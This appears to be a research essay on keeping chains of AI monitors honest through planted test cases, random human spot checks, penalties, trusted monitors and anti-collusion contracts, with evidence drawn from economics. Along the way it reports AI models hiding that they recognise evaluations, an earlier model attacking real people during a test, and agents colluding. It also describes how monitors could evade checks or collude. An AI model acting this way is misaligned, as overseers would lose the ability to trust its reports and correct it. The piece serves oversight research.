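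| Share of real cases that also arouse suspicion | Chance that an ordinary-looking case is planted | Bonus needed for the monitor to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 5% | 20 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 96 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 239 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 429 |

Planted violations work as well as before if the monitor is equally suspicious of every case. But if its suspicion is even moderately accurate, the necessary bonus soon becomes impractical. The overseer therefore has to know how often the monitor suspects a test during its daily work, and AISI's 96% figure covers only tests.

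A monitor may recognize a planted violation without saying so in its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A better measure would be to mix planted cases with real ones, reward the monitor for guessing which are which, and see whether it does better than chance.

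Planted faults will be harder to recognise if the overseer puts them into real code that is on its way to release. For example, it could undo an old repair to bring back a fault that a developer once introduced by accident. A test built around an invented company and an invented scandal is much easier to spot.

### When a mistaken suspicion helps

A monitor responds to what it believes, so a real case that it mistakes for a test gives it the same reason to be honest as a planted one. If a reviewer believes that half of all cases are planted, it expects to gain 0.5 × 20 = 10 from looking, even if the true share is 1%. A bonus of 2 would be enough to keep it looking. Rahman cites a similar effect in the New York police, where internal investigators assigned a few honest officers to join corruption rings. There were few informants, but no officer could be certain who they were.

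Too much suspicion makes blind accusations look safer to a monitor. If it thinks half the cases are planted, it expects a penalty for only half of its blind reports, so the penalty must be at least 2 to deter them. The minimum rises to 10 if it thinks 90% are planted, and to 25 at 96%. An overseer with a very suspicious monitor can therefore offer smaller bonuses but needs much heavier penalties for false reports.

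The effect also depends on what the monitor takes the test to mean. A monitor has reason to be careful if it thinks somebody knows the right answer, but if it thinks none of the test is real, it may conclude that its report doesn't matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a security test in which an earlier Claude model tried to attack real people outside the exercise. When the test was repeated, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. This belief did not restrain the model and may have made its behaviour worse. However, the model also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed, so the belief cannot fully explain the attacks.

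In its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic tells the model that it may say so when it suspects a test but that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A monitor that followed this advice would check every case, whether or not it recognised the planted violations, and the overseer would need those violations only to confirm that it was checking.

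## Ending the chain on evidence or people outside it

Planted violations give the inspector a reason to work even though no monitor comes after it, but only if it can't recognise them. Another option is for a person to redo some of its checks, which the overseer picks at random after the inspector has reported. If a person redoes a share *s* of the inspections and exposes neglect half the time, an idle inspector loses *s* × 0.5 × 10 on average. It therefore does its duty when

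*s* ≥ *c*/(*dP*),

which is 20% in the running example and 2% if the penalty is 100. (The chance that a last monitor is honest has to reach the same threshold.)

The other monitors don't have to redo everything either. The table shows how little work is left for people if each level redoes just enough of the work below it.

| Work | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the reviewer reads | 125 | 125,000 |
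| Reviews that the auditor redoes | 25 | 2,500 |
| Audits that the inspector redoes | 5 | 50 |
| Inspections that a person redoes | 1 | 1 |

Without the auditor and the inspector, people would have to redo 25 of every 125 reviews. Extra monitors are useless if whoever is at the end of the chain is idle, but when a diligent person is there, each extra monitor cuts the human work to a fifth, or to a fiftieth with the heavier penalty.

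These figures depend on how well people can judge the work. If a person who redoes a neglected inspection exposes the neglect only one time in ten, a penalty of 10 is enough only if people redo every inspection. Even an idle inspector is right most of the time, so the person also needs a record of what the inspector did, or some cases with planted violations.

Somebody also has to make sure that people do the spot checks. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. It advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so they didn't need to be unusually honest to run it. A company that loses customers when its code fails has a similar reason to check its monitors, though an employee who does the checking may not.

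### What a penalty of 100 could be

A penalty of 100 means a loss 100 times as large as what the inspector saves by skipping one case. In training, the developer can deduct 100 points instead of 10. But heavy, rare penalties are hard to learn from. With a penalty of 10 and spot checks on 20% of cases, an inspector that neglects 50 practice cases has a 0.5% chance of never being penalized. With a penalty of 100 and spot checks on 2%, the chance is 61%. The developer can avoid this problem by checking far more cases in training than people will check later, as long as the inspector doesn't learn to tell training from later use.

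Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing algorithms learned to collude less as the penalty in their training rose, and hardly at all when it was very large. For systems already in use, they suggest taking away tools, shared memory or communication channels, or temporarily or permanently excluding the systems from valuable work.

Exclusion would not punish the inspector in the running example, because each case it handles properly leaves it 1 worse off. If it instead gained 2 from every case, exclusion from 50 cases would amount to a penalty of 100. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a developer could change a banned model by 1% and release it under a new name with a clean record.

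### Back-checks on pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of spot checks as part of a larger reform in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. An audit often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors sometimes made them up.

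The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen by lot, the rules changed in four ways over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, while other plants paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The auditors knew the rate.
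- In the second year, auditors received between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at plants in both groups. The table shows how many readings of particulates, an air pollutant, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, the range an auditor might choose when inventing a safe figure.

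| Source of the readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

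The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the back-checks, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher pay without working harder if nobody checked them, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. The separate evidence for back-checks is weaker, and comes from the ordinary system, where auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants.

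Nobody back-checked the colleges, so they were the last monitors in a real chain, and they evidently did their work. Under the ordinary system, they found particulates above the limit in 59% of readings, while the auditors reported this in 7%. The colleges never audited such plants commercially, so they had no clients to please. Duflo and colleagues caution that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

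Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study.

A last monitor can be worth having even when its own honesty is in doubt. J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, reviewed 21 studies in *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* (2020). In one, an Indonesian experiment, audits of road projects left villages $245 better off per audit after all costs, although the auditing agency itself had a reputation for corruption. The review also found that audits work better when authorities can punish those responsible. In Brazil, audits reduced corruption in local purchasing but did not improve health care, where authorities could not clearly identify the officials at fault.

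The clearest lesson from Gujarat for AI monitors is that a worker should not choose its own reviewer. When the models that Golchin and Wetter tested could choose who received their reports, they mostly avoided the most senior reviewer.

### Evidence that needs no honest reporter

Engineering colleges could expose false readings because anybody with the right equipment can measure pollution again. Mathematical proofs allow even stronger evidence. If a worker writes one in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and anybody can rerun the program. The program's result doesn't depend on incentives, so the overseer doesn't need to provide any.

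| Kind of work | Evidence from outside the chain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | A program checks each step | Whether the theorem is the one the overseer wanted |
| Code with clear requirements | The overseer reruns the tests | Cases that no test covers |
| Short-term forecast | The outcome | Whether a single success was luck |
| Advice about the distant future | None in time to help | Almost everything |

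The third column can hide serious failures. Suppose a worker has to prove that its program always returns a sorted list. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof checker will accept the proof. Somebody still has to notice that the requirement should also have ruled out missing items. In Vaid's experiments, many agents wrote incorrect code because a faulty test required it, so rerunning that test would have confirmed the wrong answer.

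Outcomes such as a crash on a customer's computer come late and reveal only one kind of mistake. A crash may expose bad code that the inspector approved, but if the inspector rejects good code, nobody finds out because the code never reaches a customer. An inspector held responsible only for crashes can therefore protect itself by rejecting everything.

Strulovici warns that evidence is only as good as its source, however often people re-examine it. Police in Germany, Austria and France suspected a serial killer after finding the same woman's DNA in samples from 40 crime scenes over 15 years, but the DNA came from an employee of the factory that made their cotton swabs. Retesting the same swabs would have found her DNA again. An overseer of AI monitors would make a similar mistake if it relied on rereading a test log that the AI worker had written. It should run the tests itself, on a machine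 that no system in the chain can alter.

Evidence can also disappear. The historian Fritz Tobias argued that a lone arsonist set fire to the German parliament in 1933. He had a sworn statement from 1955 that contradicted this, but he kept it hidden until he died. It became public only in 2019, when most other evidence had long been lost. A monitor that controls the only copy of a log could hide it in the same way, so the overseer needs its own copy.

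### Monitors that the overseer trusts

When no such evidence exists, the overseer can end the chain with a monitor it trusts. The overseer may trust a model because its training and test results suggest it is honest, or because it is too limited to deceive the overseer. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use models safely even if the models work against their developers, often use a weaker, trusted model to watch a stronger one.

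A monitor can deter neglect even if it misses most of it. In the running example, an inspector that is certain to do its duty needs to catch an idle auditor only 10% of the time to keep the auditor working, or 1% of the time if the penalty is 100.

However, the auditor must not be able to predict what the inspector will miss. If the inspector can follow simple code but not cryptography, an auditor that knows this will neglect only the reviews of cryptographic code. An average detection rate of 10% then gives no protection where the inspector is weakest. People who do spot checks face the same problem with work they can't follow.

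### Why some honesty may be necessary

Monitoring fails in Strulovici's chain of accusers because neighbours bribe each other. But *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* uses blood samples to illustrate a result that doesn't depend on bribery. Strulovici finds that nobody learns anything if four conditions hold together: the investigators don't care about the truth, evidence is scarce, the truth never comes out by itself, and the investigators report one after another.

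The result also covers witnesses who learn something without effort, provided each has small private reasons to prefer one report over another.

Removing any one of the conditions can make learning possible. Later outcomes reveal some of the truth, and evidence that anyone can reproduce never runs out. Two monitors can also report at the same time, as in Kofman and Lawarrée's simpler design. Strulovici notes, however, that they may agree on an answer beforehand and that whoever collects the reports also needs a reason to be honest. If the overseer can use none of these methods, it needs at least one investigator who cares about the truth, or who the others believe cares about it.

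Evidence about an AI system can be scarce even though people can copy software freely. Strulovici's example of an experiment on people illustrates a similar problem, since someone who has taken part once knows what to expect and can't serve as a fresh subject again. A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier sessions can take the same test any number of times. But if the questions get into its successor's training data, they can't serve as a fresh test for the successor. An overseer who relies on secret tests should therefore keep the old model and the questions so that somebody else can repeat the test.

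Hurwicz is more optimistic than Strulovici and expects self-interest will often be enough. They disagree only in part, because Hurwicz relies on voters and ambitious officials who are outside the corrupt group and gain from the truth. In Brazil, according to J-PAL's review, voters who saw audit results before an election gave less support to officials who had committed more corrupt acts. Strulovici's investigators need to fear the public only if someone the public trusts tells it what happened.

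### Guardians in a circle

Hurwicz arranges the guards in a circle, so the chain has no end. He says this works if watching a guard is enough to make that guard truthful, but that is in doubt because all the guards neglecting their duty is also an equilibrium.

If everybody knew that one guard was honest, the bad equilibrium would disappear, wherever that guard stood in the circle. Suppose the auditor watches the reviewer, the inspector watches the auditor and the reviewer watches the inspector. If the reviewer is honest, the inspector has to do its duty, so the auditor does too. In an open chain, an honest reviewer at the bottom would not have this effect on the monitors above it.

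Strulovici objects that guards in a circle can collude because each has some control over its own guard. The auditor can report the reviewer, the reviewer can report the inspector, and the inspector can report the auditor. The reviewer could therefore offer to overlook the inspector's neglect in exchange for a promise to report the auditor if the auditor ever reports the reviewer. The auditor may then keep quiet because of this threat, even if it receives nothing.

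### Workers who report on each other

*Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents* (Chandrasekher, 2015) shows how an overseer could break up this kind of collusion by measuring results. In the paper's model, an employer can't see how hard the members of a team work, but the members can see each other's effort. In each period, they choose how hard to work, report publicly on their colleagues, and then produce a result that the employer can observe. Good results are more likely when more of them work hard.

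The basic contract builds on one by the economist Ching-to Ma. Someone who receives a good report gets a secure wage and can accuse a colleague of shirking. An accusation works like a bet that the result will be bad. The accuser gains money if it is bad and loses money if it is good.

Suppose results are good 90% of the time when everybody works and 50% of the time when one person shirks. An accuser gains 4 after a bad result and loses 1 after a good one. A true accusation is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average, while a false one is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. The employer can therefore reward true accusations without encouraging false ones, and doesn't need to know who is honest.

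If the team works together for a known number of periods, collusion unravels backward from the last period, as it does between two models that review each other's work.

Without a known end, employees can cover for each other indefinitely, since an accusation would end a profitable arrangement. Larger rewards don't solve this when the employer can impose only small losses on a false accuser. If the gain after a bad result rises from 4 to 20 and the loss stays at 1, a false accusation is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so employees will accuse innocent colleagues.

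Chandrasekher adds a statistical test. The employer compares the team's results over a long period with what an honest, hard-working team would produce. If the results differ too much, every member gets a low wage from then on. Once the members realise that the team will fail the test, they have no future cooperation left to protect, so collusion unravels for the rest of the period. If the members care enough about the future, the employer does nearly as well in every equilibrium as it would with a team that always worked hard.

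The test in the proof is far too slow for practical use. Its review periods keep getting longer, and even the hundredth, which lasts ten billion rounds, allows a drop of almost ten percentage points in the share of good results. An overseer of AI monitors can use an ordinary test instead. Suppose 90% of approved changes should work, and the overseer treats fewer than 85 working changes in 100 as a failure. If the true share falls to 80%, the overseer will detect the drop 87% of the time. When nothing is wrong, the overseer will raise a false alarm 4% of the time.

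Besides a good test, the contract requires team members who see each other's effort, care about later periods and cannot pay each other. The employer must also measure the results without relying on the team, because a group of AI monitors that decided for themselves which changes worked would simply report 90%.

### Agents that look for collusion

Idowu and colleagues propose giving some AI agents the job of exposing others. An agent doing ordinary work could earn a bounty by reporting another agent, and an overseer would pay the bounty after verifying the report. A "shadow agent" would watch the others without taking part in their work, and another kind of agent would disturb the environment to see whether suspicious coordination continued.

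The survey did not test these proposals, and Idowu and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly conceptual. The simulations in *Breaking the Secret* come closest to testing the bounty. In them, a reward for reporting collusion reduced it among the GPT agents but did not end it.

Idowu and colleagues list several ways the idea could fail. Agents might file false reports against competitors, punish those who report them, or take turns breaking the rules and collecting the bounty. An agent that has learned to coordinate through training may also not represent its behavior as collusion, and so would not report it.

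Shadow agents have no share in the work they watch, so they have one less reason to protect it. But if watching takes effort and nobody checks them, they are in the same position as the inspector.
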